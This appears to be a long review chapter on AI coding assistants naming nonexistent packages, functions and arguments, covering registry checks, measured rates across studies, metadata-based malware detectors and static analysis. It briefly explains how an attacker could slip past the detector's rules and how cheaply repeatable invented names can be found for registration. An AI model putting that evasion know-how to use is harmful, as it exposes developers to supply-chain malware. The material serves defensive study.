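| What the checker finds | Did the package exist when the model named it? | Suggested category |
|---|---|---|
| 404 from both endpoints in both rounds | No, unless someone has since deleted it | Invented |
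| 200, created before the response | Yes | Real |
| 200, created after the response | No | Invented, registered later |
| npm security placeholder from before the response | Only as a placeholder | Removed malware |
| npm record of an unpublished package | Depends on the date of withdrawal | Unpublished |
| PyPI project with no files | Unclear | Unknown |
| Errors or conflicting answers | Unclear | Unknown, to be retried |

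It is best to decide how to treat placeholders, unpublished packages and projects without files before the first lookup, because an evaluator who decides later might, even unintentionally, choose the rule that gives the more interesting result. Churilov wrote an analysis plan in advance but still had to settle these cases after the live checks had begun, though before seeing any comparison between groups of names.

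Attackers cannot register some of the names that are absent from a registry. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote code that loaded `@opentelemetry/auto`, which does not exist. The code will fail, but the `@opentelemetry` scope, which contains 170 packages, already has an owner, and no outsider can publish there. The same protection applies to the `@ember` modules that models mistook for packages. PyPI has no scopes, but it keeps a list of prohibited names. According to an earlier version of the study, Churilov sent PyPI's security team more than a hundred names that all five models had invented, and the team replied that outsiders could register only 41 of them. An estimate of exposure to slopsquatting should therefore exclude names that outsiders cannot register, although a count of broken code should still include them.

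### Go, Rust and Java

Go has no central registry of short names. Programmers identify a package by a path that looks like a web address, such as `github.com/gorilla/mux`, and the `go` command usually fetches it through a proxy server that stores copies. *Secure or Suspect?* (Haque, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested install commands written by language models by checking whether each address was reachable, and counted the unreachable ones as hallucinated.

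This test can produce both false passes and false failures. A page may load even if it contains no Go code. The path `github.com/aws/aws-sdk-go/aws/session` is a correct import, but it fails the test because its last two parts refer to folders inside the project, and GitHub has no web page at that address. The test also treats a timeout as evidence of an invented package. A more accurate test would query the proxy as the `go` command does, trying shorter versions of the path until one matches.

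Ownership also works differently in Go. Haque and colleagues found that most of the invented paths pointed to malformed or nonexistent locations on GitHub or golang.org. An attacker could publish at an invented GitHub path if the account name in it were free, but only the Go project can publish under golang.org.

Rust is closer to Python because it has a central registry, crates.io, with a flat list of names, so the same kind of lookup works. Hyphens in a package name become underscores in code, and sometimes the names differ more. For instance, the package `md-5` is imported as `md5`, which is also the name of a different package. The manifest, `Cargo.toml`, is therefore a better source of package names than the code.

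Registry size also affects the result. Krishna and colleagues counted about 170,000 packages on crates.io and 3.4 million on npm. They suggest that an arbitrary name is more likely to match an existing package on npm, which would make JavaScript's rate of invented names look lower. A difference in rates between two languages may therefore partly reflect the sizes of their registries.

Many Java projects fetch packages from a central repository, Maven Central, although Spracklen and colleagues left out Java because they considered it not to rely on one. A Java package has a group and an artifact name, as in `com.google.guava:guava`, and a checker needs both. Imports are little help, since code that uses this package imports from `com.google.common`. The build file, usually `pom.xml` or `build.gradle`, contains the full name. Maven Central also requires publishers to prove that they control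 the domain or account behind a group name, which makes it harder to register a package under someone else's group name. Hillah and colleagues studied only Python, and suggest Java as a good test of how well their method works on registries with other rules.

### Registered names that look suspicious

A registry lookup also returns 200 for a squatted name. Krishna and colleagues give two examples from RubyGems, the registry for Ruby. The package `langchain` appears unrelated to the well-known AI library, whose official Ruby package is `langchainrb`. The package `arangodb` is a harmless placeholder from a security engineer. In the description, the engineer warns users that they may have installed it because ChatGPT made up the name.

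Hillah and colleagues therefore added rules that use a package's PyPI metadata. Each rule applies only to packages that first appeared within the previous 180 days, and each has a starting estimate of how often packages that match it turn out to be bad. They express this estimate as a Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution, which works like a record of past packages in which *a* were bad and *b* were harmless. Its mean is *a* / (*a* + *b*).

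One package that triggered a rule is pyzenith, a self-described framework for optimising machine-learning models. It appeared on PyPI on 18 December 2025, 156 days before the researchers took their snapshot on 23 May 2026.

| Rule for a recent package | Starting estimate | Mean | Does pyzenith match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has only one release | Beta(4, 6) | 0.40 | No, it has 18 |
| The author field is empty or a placeholder | Beta(3, 7) | 0.30 | Yes |
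| The summary is empty or a single word | Beta(2.5, 7.5) | 0.25 | No |

If a package matches several rules, the detector takes the highest mean instead of combining the probabilities, because all three rules require a recent package and so their signals overlap. Only one rule applies to pyzenith, so its score is 0.30. A name that returns 404 starts at 0.98. The researchers suggest that a user could send anything above 0.20 to a person for review and block only scores above 0.90. With those settings, pyzenith would go to review.

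Suppose the reviewer finds that pyzenith is legitimate. The estimate becomes Beta(3, 8), with a mean of 3/11, or about 0.27. If pyzenith had been malicious, the estimate would have become Beta(4, 7), with a mean of about 0.36. After 20 packages, all harmless, the mean would be 3/30, or 0.10, although the paper gives 0.13. These updates apply to the rule, so the next recent package with an empty author field would also start at 0.27. To avoid reviewing pyzenith again, the user would have to add it to a separate list of approved packages.

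Hillah and colleagues say that pyzenith may well be a legitimate young project, and OSV had no malware record for it on the day of the snapshot. The models had not invented the name, since the researchers had put it in the prompt. The example therefore shows how the rules work, but it is not evidence that they catch attackers. The researchers based the starting estimates on what they label engineering judgement, not on measurements, and gave each one the weight of only ten observations so that real findings would soon outweigh it. The study's own labels come from the same kind of registry lookup as the flags, so they can't be used to establish whether the flags were right.

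The author rule probably raises many false alarms. The Python Packaging User Guide makes the author field optional and allows publishers to put a name in the email field instead. Modern build tools do this automatically when a publisher supplies both a name and an email address, which leaves the author field empty for ordinary packages. A checker should read both fields before treating the author as missing.

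An attacker can also avoid the rules easily, either by inventing an author, writing a longer summary and uploading a second release, or by waiting. Even with its metadata unchanged, pyzenith would have stopped matching after 16 June 2026, when it passed the 180-day limit.

Similarity to a known name is another possible signal, but it is weaker in large registries. Of the 104 names that all five of Churilov's models invented, more than half were one edit (one added, removed or changed character) away from a registered package, and 81 were within two edits. Churilov dropped the two-edit test because a match at that distance means little among millions of registered names.

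## How often assistants name packages that do not exist

Published rates of invented package names range from near zero to more than 60%. Most of that variation comes from the choice of models, the prompts and the unit of counting, so a rate is hard to interpret without knowing all three.

### The 2024 baseline

Spracklen and colleagues supplied the baseline for later work. They tested 16 models: three of OpenAI's GPT models and 13 that anyone could download. All 16 wrote Python and 14 also wrote JavaScript. Each model received 19,200 prompts per language, which produced 576,000 code samples in total. The output contained 2.23 million package references, and 440,445 of them (19.7%) were to packages that were not in the registries. These references included 205,474 distinct names.

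The 19.7% mostly reflects the open models, which invented 21.7% of the packages they named, against 5.2% for the GPT models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59%, and the best open model, a small version of DeepSeek Coder, had a rate of 13.63%. The three GPT models' rates (3.59%, 4.05% and 5.76%) average 4.5%, so the 5.2% presumably gives more weight to GPT-3.5, which had the highest rate of the three. The open models were mostly small and ran with compressed weights, so their licence may have had little to do with the difference, which the researchers describe as a gap between commercial and open-source models.

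To test whether models repeat invented names, the researchers took 500 prompts that had produced one and ran each prompt ten more times. In 43% of cases the same name came back all ten times, and in 39% it never came back. The researchers also found that 58% of names came back more than once, so only about 3% came back exactly once. An attacker can therefore tell which names are repeatable by running the same prompts again.

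This sample over-represents persistent names, because a name that appears in only one answer out of ten will usually be missing from the first run. The 43% is a fair estimate of how often a name that one user has seen will also appear for the next user who asks the same question, but it is too high as an estimate of the share of all the names a model might invent that persist.

Different models rarely invented the same package name, and 81% of the distinct names were never produced by more than one model. Only 13.4% of the invented Python names were within two edits of a real package name, so few looked like typing errors. On npm, the JavaScript registry, 8.7% of the Python names existed, which suggests that the models sometimes confused the two languages. Less than 0.2% were names of packages that existed on PyPI before 2023 but were later deleted.

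The researchers also retrained two of the models on their own answers after removing the invented names. For the 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek Coder, its rate of invented names fell from 16.1% to 2.7%, but it also became much worse at writing working code. Its score on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming tasks with tests, fell from 51.4% to 25.3%.

### The 2026 replication and its corrections

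In April 2026, Churilov gave the same prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, and collected 199,840 responses. In the first three versions of the study, Churilov compared the package names with saved lists from 2025 and reported that 4.6% to 6.1% of mentions were invented. For the fourth version, in November 2026, Churilov looked up the flagged names in the live registries, and the range fell to 3.6% to 5.0%. The new figures replace those in the earlier versions and in a workshop paper.

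The old method flagged 1,394 of Claude Haiku 4.5's package mentions, and the new one left 1,098 flagged.

| Reason for removing the flag | Mentions | Was the flag a false alarm? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct import name of a real package | 189 | Yes |
| Package already existed when the model named it | 51 | Yes |
| Name that no registry would accept | 44 | Depends on the purpose of the study |
| Registry evidence was inconclusive | 11 | Unknown |
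| Spelling variant of an existing package | 1 | Yes |

At least 241 of the original flags, or 17%, were therefore false alarms. Restoring the 44 impossible names, as a study of broken code might, would raise Haiku's rate from 3.6% to about 3.8%. The 11 unknowns could add at most 0.04 percentage points. Import names were the largest correction for all five models, at 144 to 207 mentions per model.

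The recheck covered only names that the old method had flagged, so it could only clear real packages and lower the rates. It could not catch invalid names that the old lists had wrongly accepted, such as packages deleted between the date of the lists and April 2026. The resulting error is probably small, because Spracklen and colleagues found few deleted packages among the invented names they studied.

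Correct imports had also inflated the list of names that all five models invent. Churilov reported 127 such names, but the stored data contained 139. After the recheck, 104 remained, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. Of the names removed, 26 came from correct import statements.

The 104 names make up less than 5% of the 2,282 distinct names that the models invented, but they account for 2,699 of the five models' 6,363 invented mentions, or 42%. A registry that blocked these names would prevent a large share of the failed or dangerous installs, and an attacker would gain as much from registering them. The models differ more in the other names they invented. On average, two models shared only 22% of the names that either one invented. The highest overlap was 34%, between DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini.

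Churilov concludes that the models of 2026 perform at the level of the best commercial models of 2024. The two sets of rates are less comparable than the shared prompts suggest, because the 2024 figures come mostly from asking models to list packages, and Churilov didn't apply the November corrections to the 2024 names. The newer models may have improved by more than the difference between the rates, or not at all.

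### Mentions, responses and refusals

The rates so far are mention-level rates, the share of all package mentions that are invented. A generation-level rate is the share of all responses that contain at least one invented name. The two can rank the same models differently, as Churilov's results show:

| Model | Invented share of mentions | Share of all responses with an invented name | Responses without usable code | Share of usable responses with an invented name |
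|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% | 3.1% |

GPT-5.4-mini ranks worst by the first measure and best by the second, because a response without usable code can't contain an invented import. The last column removes this advantage by dividing the generation-level rate by the share of responses that contained usable code. GPT-5.4-mini then drops to third, and Haiku ranks first.

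Even this adjustment is imperfect. The prompts that GPT-5.4-mini left unanswered may have been the ones most likely to produce invented names. Some may also have needed no code, since not every Stack Overflow question does, in which case an empty answer would have been reasonable.

The top and bottom of the ranking are also less certain than they appear in the table. GPT-5.4-mini's mention-level rate doesn't differ significantly from Gemini's or DeepSeek's, and its generation-level rate doesn't differ significantly from Haiku's. The data do support the conclusion that Haiku invents a smaller share of the packages it names than any of the other four models.

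The mention-level rate shows how far to trust a single suggested package name, while the generation-level rate is closer to a user's chance of meeting a problem in one request. Long answers make the two rates diverge. When Djire and colleagues asked a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for Rust packages, 63.1% of all the names it gave were invented. The average of the per-prompt rates was lower, at 39.8%, because the longest lists contained the most invented names.

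### Language and prompt source

All five models Churilov tested invented package names more often in Python than in JavaScript. Measured per package mention, the gap was 2.3 to 3.5 percentage points. Between 3.9% and 5.9% of Python responses contained an invented name, compared with 0.6% to 1.1% of JavaScript responses. Spracklen and colleagues had found the opposite, with average rates of 15.8% for Python and 21.3% for JavaScript.

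Churilov suggests that newer models have learned npm's naming habits better than Python's less regular ones. The change of method is another possible reason, because correct imports missing from Churilov's table of import names count as invented, and these false alarms mainly affect Python.

The source of the prompts mattered about as much as the language. Averaged over the five models, the mention-level rates were:

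| Prompts | Older material | Material from 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow questions | 2.28% | 3.10% |
| Requests written by a model from package descriptions | 4.79% | 5.44% |

GPT-5.4-mini's rate was 1.5% on the older Stack Overflow questions and 6.3% on the requests about packages from 2023, so changing the prompts alone can quadruple the measured rate. Spracklen and colleagues designed the 2023 set to capture packages that had only recently become popular. Those packages were no longer new to models released two or three years later, so the higher rates on this set may reflect the packages' obscurity more than their recency.

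Other prompts produce much higher or lower rates. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* found a near-zero rate of invented imports on ordinary BigCodeBench tasks. Dasu and colleagues sent 22 requests that named a nonexistent JavaScript or Rust package to DeepSeek-V3.2, and it complied with all of them. In Churilov's test, nominally the same model invented 4.8% of the packages it mentioned.

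The models that Dasu and colleagues tested caught a misspelled package name 86% of the time, but wrote code for a correctly spelled fictional one 94% of the time. Size helped less with invented packages and features than with other impossible requests. Models with at least 80 billion parameters accepted 61% of requests for things that did not exist, compared with 88% for models with 7 billion or fewer. On requests that were impossible in theory, the larger models accepted 32% and the smaller models 84%.

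### Real conversations

In *WildCode Revisited*, Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues (2025) studied code that ChatGPT had written for its users instead of code generated from artificial prompts. They found code in 82,843 conversations from WildChat, a public collection covering April 2023 to May 2024. About three quarters of these conversations used versions of GPT-3.5, and the rest used GPT-4.

The researchers extracted the imported names and compared them with lists from PyPI and npm. They checked doubtful cases using a language model with web search, then reviewed them manually. They counted 285 of the 1,984 distinct Python modules in the code (14.4%) and 21 of the 606 JavaScript packages (3.5%) as invented.

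These percentages look high beside Churilov's, but they count each name once, so a popular library in thousands of snippets has the same weight as an invented module in one. Of the 285 invented modules, 210 appeared only once and none appeared as many as 50 times. Even if the other 75 had appeared 49 times each, the total would be 3,885 invented imports in more than 60,000 Python snippets, or about one for every 16. The true total is probably far lower.

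Checking code from user conversations also produces a type of false alarm that is rare in benchmarks. If a user asks for help with a project, the code may import the user's own files, and a registry lookup will mark them as invented unless the reviewers notice. The researchers say ChatGPT tended to invent modules for uncommon or "user-defined" functionality, which is where these false alarms would occur.

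Python did worse than JavaScript here too, although the models were from the same period as those that Spracklen and colleagues tested. Khanmohammadi and colleagues read import statements, as did Churilov, so this is some evidence that the reversal comes from the method and not from newer models. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the 2024 averages mainly cover open models and the WildChat figures cover only ChatGPT.

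The researchers also gave some of the original prompts to five newer models, which invented 47 of 403 Python modules (11.7%) and 21 of 325 JavaScript packages (6.5%). The invented share fell for Python but rose for JavaScript, although the researchers conclude that newer models invent fewer packages. The samples also differ, because the newer models received only prompts that had previously led to insecure code. The invented share of distinct names also depends on how much code is collected, because popular libraries soon stop adding new names while one-off inventions keep adding them.

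### Small and local models

The open models with the highest rates of invented package names are small. Djire and colleagues tested eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on four languages. The share of invented names ranged from 16.1% for Mistral 7B to 47.9% for the smallest Qwen model. In the three families where they tested two sizes, the larger model's rate was 18 to 20 percentage points lower. DeepSeek V3.2, an open model with 671 billion parameters, had a rate in the same range as the commercial models in Churilov's test. The 2024 gap between open and commercial models therefore looks more like a gap between small and large ones.

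Djire and colleagues also measured how much such figures rise when a lookup wrongly counts standard-library modules, such as `os` or `json`, as invented packages. With default settings, this mistake raised the average Python rate from 24.7% to 32.3%. The largest increase they found was 9.4 points, with a different way of generating answers. Churilov checked for the same mistake and found no standard-library names among those flagged.

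*Names Can Hurt*, from August 2026, is about models small enough to run on a developer's own computer, although its two researchers ran theirs through the cloud service Groq. They gave Llama 3.1 8B 300 handwritten Python requests. Of these, 114 (38%) triggered a retry, and 86 (28.7%) still had a flagged package afterwards. The second rate was 0% to 10% on routine tasks and 40% to 73% on adversarial prompts, which were meant to provoke invented package names. Because 105 of the 300 prompts were adversarial, the overall rate depends mostly on the mix of prompts.

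The study's 179 flags include many likely false alarms. Of these flags, 36 were for `pil`. The detector translates an import name into a package name only if PyPI returns a 404. PyPI has a package called `pil`, so the detector doesn't translate the name to Pillow and can flag a correct import. The names `faiss`, `tabula`, `haystack`, `camelot` and `skimage` are also correct import names of real packages. These six names account for 54 flags, or 30% of the total. Some may have come from install commands, where a warning would be justified, but the study's counts don't separate install commands from imports.

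Ten of the prompts asked for a made-up package by name. Llama proposed that exact package only once, and six times it suggested real packages instead. This is a much better result than Dasu and colleagues found for small models, but ten prompts are too few to tell whether the models differ or the made-up packages were easier to recognize as fake.

### How often someone registers an invented name

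An accident let Churilov test whether publishing invented package names leads people to register them. On 29 April 2026, Churilov sent the list of names that all five models had invented to PyPI's security team and to Socket, a security company. The next day, Churilov mistakenly published the list in the study's public code repository, where it remained until 7 November. The other invented names had never been public, so Churilov could compare registrations between the two groups.

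By 7 November, someone had registered 25 of the 2,282 names, or about 1.1%. One was among the 104 names that all five models had invented, and 24 were among the other 2,178. For those 24, the median delay was 89 days. Before checking the registries, Churilov had also planned to compare the published names with names that exactly four models had invented, matched by frequency and length. In that comparison, 0 of 87 published names and 2 of 101 unpublished names had been registered.

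The difference was −2.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval −6.9 to +2.5). Churilov therefore detected no effect of publication, but a modest effect remains possible. If about 1% of names would have been registered anyway, the interval still allows for an increase of 2.5 points, which would more than triple that rate. With groups of this size, the study had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if publication raised the rate from 1% to about 10.5%.

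The list also reached few people, with 20 downloads of an archived copy and one public copy of the repository, so the experiment can't show what would happen if a popular website published the names. It also had no control group of plausible names that no model had produced, so it can't show how many of the 25 registrations had anything to do with language models.

The intentions of most of the owners are also unknown. Churilov did not inspect the contents of 22 of the 25 packages. Of the other three, one had contained malware, one was an openly declared name reservation, and the one from the published list was empty.

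At least 23 of the names the models suggested had previously belonged to malicious packages that the registries later removed. Placeholders occupy the 13 npm names, so the ten PyPI names are riskier, unless PyPI has blocked them. Finding such names is cheap. Churilov estimates that generating all the responses cost about $1,160.

### Current models and agents without a measured rate

These studies leave out many of the tools that developers use in late 2026. The newest models Churilov tested date from March, and two of the five, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, are their makers' smaller models. GPT-5.4-mini was the only OpenAI model and ran only at minimal reasoning effort. Churilov tested no agents, and all the prompts had been public for more than a year.

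*YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) tested newer systems: Claude Opus 5.5 in the coding agent Claude Code, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in a similar agent called OpenCode. The researchers counted outdated package versions, not invented names. They also built each of their 60 tasks around one of the ten most-downloaded packages in its registry, which gave the agents little reason to invent one. Their tool does block packages that don't exist. To demonstrate this, they asked Claude Code to add a made-up Java package without checking the registry, and it tried to do so. This was a single staged request, so it doesn't show how often assistants invent package names.

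Hsu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmless Yet Harmful*, found invented package names in 1% to 2% of responses from Claude Code, OpenCode and OpenHands under ordinary instructions. All three apparently ran the older model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, so these figures can't be used as rates for Claude Opus 5.5 or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Getting comparable rates for current systems would require running the same unpublished prompts with and without registry access and recording every attempted install.

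## Checking that functions, arguments and versions exist

Code that passes a registry lookup can still call a function the library doesn't have, include an argument the function doesn't accept, pass the wrong type of data, or make a call that works only in another version of the library.

### The errors that Python raises

In current versions of pandas, a correct replacement for the `append` line in the brightness program is `table = pd.concat([table, pd.DataFrame([row])], ignore_index=True)`. An assistant could get this line, or the sorting line after it, wrong in several ways:

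| Fault | Example | Error in pandas 2.0 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Method missing from this version | `table.append(row)` | `AttributeError` |
| Missing function, imported by name | `from pandas import append` | `ImportError` |
| Invented argument | `table.sort_values("brightness", descending=True)` | `TypeError` |
| Wrong type (a table instead of a list of tables) | `pd.concat(table)` | `TypeError` |

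Python raises the same type of error whether pandas has removed a method or never had it. To tell the two apart, a checker has to look the name up in older versions too.

Many names that seem invented existed in an earlier version of a library or exist elsewhere. Miranda-Pena and colleagues illustrate their four error types with four pieces of model-written code. One calls `tf.Session`, which existed in TensorFlow 1. Another imports joblib from `sklearn.externals`, where older versions of scikit-learn kept a copy. A third passes `suffixes` to `DataFrame`, although that argument belongs to pandas' `merge` function. The last imports `numpy_indexed`, a real package that was missing from the test environment.

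The type of error is therefore only a rough guide to the cause, and checking for only the four types can miss hallucinations. For example, `np.random.choice` accepts only a one-dimensional list of options, so passing it a list of coordinate pairs raises a `ValueError`, which is not one of the four. Errors are even less informative in JavaScript. Calling a missing function raises a `TypeError`, but functions ignore extra arguments, so an invented argument may have no visible effect.

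### Four ways to check a call without running it

Static analysis means checking code by reading it with a program, without running it. The most common tools for this in Python are the type checkers Mypy and Pyright, which programmers already use on their own code. Pyright would check the `append` line roughly as follows:

1. It reads `table = pd.DataFrame(...)` and infers that `table` is a DataFrame.
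2. It finds the DataFrame entry in the type stubs, which are files that list a library's functions, arguments and return types without the code inside them.
3. It looks for `append` in that entry. Stubs for pandas 2.0 or later have no such method, so it reports an error.
4. If the method does exist, it compares the arguments with the listed ones and uses the return type to check the next call.

Mypy works in a similar way but relies more on type annotations, which programmers add to state each variable's type. By default, it has long skipped the body of any function without annotations. `brightness_table` has none, so Mypy would miss the `append` call unless the evaluator turned on `--check-untyped-defs`. Both tools will usually accept any call to a library that has no suitable stubs if they can't infer the types from its source code.

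A grammar is a narrower check. Miranda-Pena and colleagues wrote a script that turns the function names and arguments in a library's built-in documentation into formal rules. After `np.`, for example, the code must match a NumPy function with permitted arguments. The grammar recognises a call only by the library's name or alias, so it missed the invented argument `punctuation_pattern` in a call to `CountVectorizer`, which the code had imported by name. It also wrongly flagged the valid setting `dtype=tf.int32`, because the documentation it used did not define `int32`.

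With a downloadable model, the same grammar can block invalid calls while the model is writing. This added about 12 seconds to each answer. All three small models used fewer nonexistent features on the ODEX benchmark, but results on the other two benchmarks were mixed. In one case, the grammar blocked an outdated plotting argument, and the model instead wrote a valid call that didn't do what the user had asked.

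A checker can also look up each call in a library's official documentation. *Hallucination Inspector* (Tileria, Pârțachi and colleagues, 2026) presents such a tool for Android apps written in Java. The tool first indexes every public class, constant and method, including inherited methods, from the specification that comes with Android's development kit. It then parses the generated code and looks up each constant and class. For a chain such as `a.b().c()`, it finds the type of `a`, checks that this type has a method `b`, and uses the return type of `b` to check `c`.

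To test the tool, the researchers collected 51 pieces of code that used outdated Android functions, and asked two models to update them. The prompt named the replacement function, so the models only had to write the code around it. One answer used a constant called `CONTENT_TYPE_STREAM`, which doesn't exist, and called a method that belongs to a different class. Human annotators found hallucinations like these in 26 of Qwen2.5's answers and 21 of Codestral's.

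The tool found 19 of the 26 and 19 of the 21, so its recall (the share of faulty answers that it flags) was 0.73 and 0.90. It raised no false alarms, so its precision (the share of flagged answers that have the fault) was 1.00. With only 38 flags, however, the true share of false alarms among them could still be as high as about 8%. Most of the faults it missed were arguments of the wrong type and made-up versions of callbacks, the functions that Android itself calls.

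Documentation can be incomplete, which causes false alarms. Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026), in *LibEvoBench*, found that PyTorch's documentation omitted `torch.Size` until July 2024, although the library had included it since its earliest releases. So they also installed each version and listed its contents. In 3.4% of cases, the two sources conflicted too much for a confident answer.

The remaining option is to ask a language model to judge the code. When Tileria and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini the same answers, its precision was 0.67 for Qwen2.5 and 0.50 for Codestral, so half of the Codestral answers it flagged were false alarms. Its recall was 0.67 for Qwen2.5 and 0.56 for Codestral. Comparing the text with a reference solution worked no better, because one wrong name stops the code from compiling but makes little difference to the similarity. On CodeBLEU, a common measure of similarity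 between programs, Qwen2.5's answers with inventions had a median score of 0.84, and those without had 0.83.

### How much static analysis finds

Miranda-Pena and colleagues ran the largest comparison of these methods on Python. They collected answers to the DS-1000, ODEX and BigCodeBench benchmarks from Claude 3, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and three small open models (Gemma 2 2B, Granite 3B and Qwen3 8B). Among the answers that used a nonexistent library feature, they measured how many each method flagged. The ranges below cover all six models.

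| Method | DS-1000 | ODEX | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyright | 39–85% | 26–71% | 14–44% |
| Mypy | 26–53% | 12–70% | 3–10% |
| Grammar | 13–20% | 8–18% | 6–19% |
| o3-mini as judge | 26–78% | 2–34% | 14–50% |

The 14% to 85% range that the paper highlights for static tools comes from Pyright alone. Pyright did best on the three larger models' answers to DS-1000, flagging 75% to 85% of the affected ones, while o3-mini, the judge, flagged less than 30%. o3-mini did better on the small models' mistakes, perhaps because they were more obvious. Pyright took about 2.5 seconds per answer and o3-mini about 4.

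The abstract says that 8.1% to 40% of responses contained nonexistent library features, but based on the detailed results, this range appears to be roughly their share of *errors*. Before any repair, nonexistent features accounted for 8.1% to 44.9% of errors. The paper reports their share of all responses only for the three small models, at 5.4% to 22.2%. For GPT-4, multiplying the share of errors by the share of programs that failed to run gives about 2% of responses on DS-1000 and 7% on BigCodeBench. These are rough estimates, but the same calculation reproduces the published BigCodeBench figures for Gemma and Qwen3.

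The rate of false alarms depends on which errors the evaluator wants to find. When the aim was to find all errors, Pyright's precision ranged from 28% to 95%. On GPT-4's BigCodeBench answers it was 34%, so about two thirds of the flagged programs had no error. In the brightness program, for example, if the stubs record that `cv2.imread` can return `None`, a type checker will warn about `image.mean()`, even though the line works for every readable image. The warning is useful to a programmer, but a grader that counts it as a failure will mark working code as wrong.

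For nonexistent features alone, the paper reports a precision of 1 for every method, apart from one result of 0.98. Even the o3-mini judge has a near-perfect score, so these results may not be good evidence that the methods are precise. The calculation would give a precision of 1 if it covered only answers already known to contain a hallucination, because false alarms would then be impossible.

The researchers' manual check is more informative. They read 600 answers that contained hallucinations and recorded whether Mypy or Pyright had flagged each one and whether the warning was about the actual fault.

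| Benchmark | Flagged | Flagged for the right reason | Detectable in principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | 56.7% | 37.6% | 77.0% |
| ODEX | 19.0% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| BigCodeBench | 23.0% | 10.0% | 48.5% |

On ODEX, only about one in five of the flagged answers had a warning about the actual fault. An evaluator can reduce this problem by counting only the relevant kinds of warning. In Mypy, `attr-defined` marks a missing attribute and `call-arg` marks a wrong set of arguments. The closest Pyright rules are `reportAttributeAccessIssue` and `reportCallIssue`. The evaluator can then estimate the false-alarm rate by reading a sample of the remaining warnings.

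A call that exists may still be the wrong one. When o3-mini was asked to repair the faulty programs using Pyright's warnings, the share of GPT-4's DS-1000 answers that ran rose from 76.8% to 82.1%, but the share that were correct rose only from 47.7% to 48.7%. o3-mini did slightly better on both measures without any warnings.

### Why static analysis has a ceiling

The last column of the table gives the researchers' estimates of the most that any static method could find, which range from 48.5% to 77%. These estimates depend on human judgement, though two annotators labelled a third of the cases and mostly agreed. Pyright's 85% on one model's answers can exceed the estimated maximum because it includes programs that Pyright flagged for the wrong reason.

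Some errors depend on data that isn't available to the checker. In Python, a variable can hold any type of value, and the type may depend on the input. In pandas, `table["brightness"]` returns a single column (a Series), while `table[["file", "brightness"]]` returns a DataFrame, and the two types have different methods. If the program reads the column selection from a settings file, a checker can't determine which methods will be available. A filter may also leave a table with no rows, causing a later line to fail even though every function in it exists.

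Python libraries can also create attributes while the program runs. For example, pandas lets programmers write `table.brightness` if the table has a column named "brightness". Stubs can reject every attribute they don't list, which causes false alarms for valid column names, or accept any name, which makes missing attributes harder to detect. Java has less of this problem because its variables have declared types, which helps explain the better results on Android code.

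Other cases beyond the ceiling come from unclear prompts and are not really inventions, so a better type checker would not help with them. Some BigCodeBench prompts ask for code that handles a "dataset" without specifying whether the tests will supply a DataFrame or a NumPy array. Code written for the wrong type fails with an `AttributeError` or `TypeError`, as it might if the model had invented a function or argument. Unclear inputs or outputs accounted for 37% of the sampled errors on ODEX and 34% on BigCodeBench, but only 1% on DS-1000, whose prompts are longer.

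Static analysis could also get closer to the ceiling. The most common cause of the sampled errors, accounting for 34% to 57% of them, was code in which the checker had to follow a value through several steps, such as a function nested inside another call. The researchers consider these cases feasible to detect.

### Newer models confuse versions more than they invent functions

Cipollone and colleagues tested newer models than Miranda-Pena and colleagues did, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. They divided each library's functions into stable ones, which kept the same arguments in every version tested, and evolving ones, which developers had added, removed or changed.

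| Model | Average score, stable functions | Average score, evolving functions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 |

The scores combine several tasks, such as completing a missing call and recalling a function's arguments. Adding a description of the missing function to the prompt raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points, but adding the library version made no measurable difference. The models answered without tools or extended reasoning. Turning on reasoning raised scores, but the gap between stable and evolving functions remained.

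Because the researchers had a record of every version, they could sort the wrong answers automatically. When the models chose the wrong function, they usually chose a different one that did exist or, less often in newer GPT models, one that had never existed. They almost never chose a function from another version. Version errors were more common in arguments. When a model had to list all of a function's arguments from memory, generally 6% to 14% belonged to another version.

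The function-choice tasks accept only the name in the original code and count a different function that does the same job as wrong, so these scores don't measure how often code is broken. Finding out whether an alternative works requires running it with the right version of the library.

### How GitChameleon 2.0 tests a specific version

Misra, Islah and colleagues (2025) wrote 328 Python problems covering 26 libraries for *GitChameleon 2.0*. They searched the libraries' change logs for changes that would break existing code, such as a renamed function, a new argument or a different return type. One example is pandas replacing `append` with `concat`. For each change they wrote a task, starter code and a reference solution, which took about 350 hours in total.

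Each task names an exact library version, and the evaluation runs the answer in a container (an isolated environment) with that version installed. A short visible test is available for experiments where the model can revise its code. A larger set of hidden tests determines the score. An AI coding agent based on GPT-4.1 wrote the hidden tests, with some manual corrections, and the researchers confirmed that all the tests passed in a clean container.

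On the benchmark's 2026 website, Misra and colleagues show a task that requires PyTorch 1.9.0. The code must compute the logarithm of a normal distribution's cumulative probability, and may use another library if PyTorch has no suitable function. PyTorch added the obvious function, `torch.special.log_ndtr`, only in version 1.11, so a correct answer for 1.9.0 uses SciPy instead.

The results for GPT-4.1 show how much the setting matters:

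| Setting | GPT-4.1 | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 48.5% | 51.2% (o1) |
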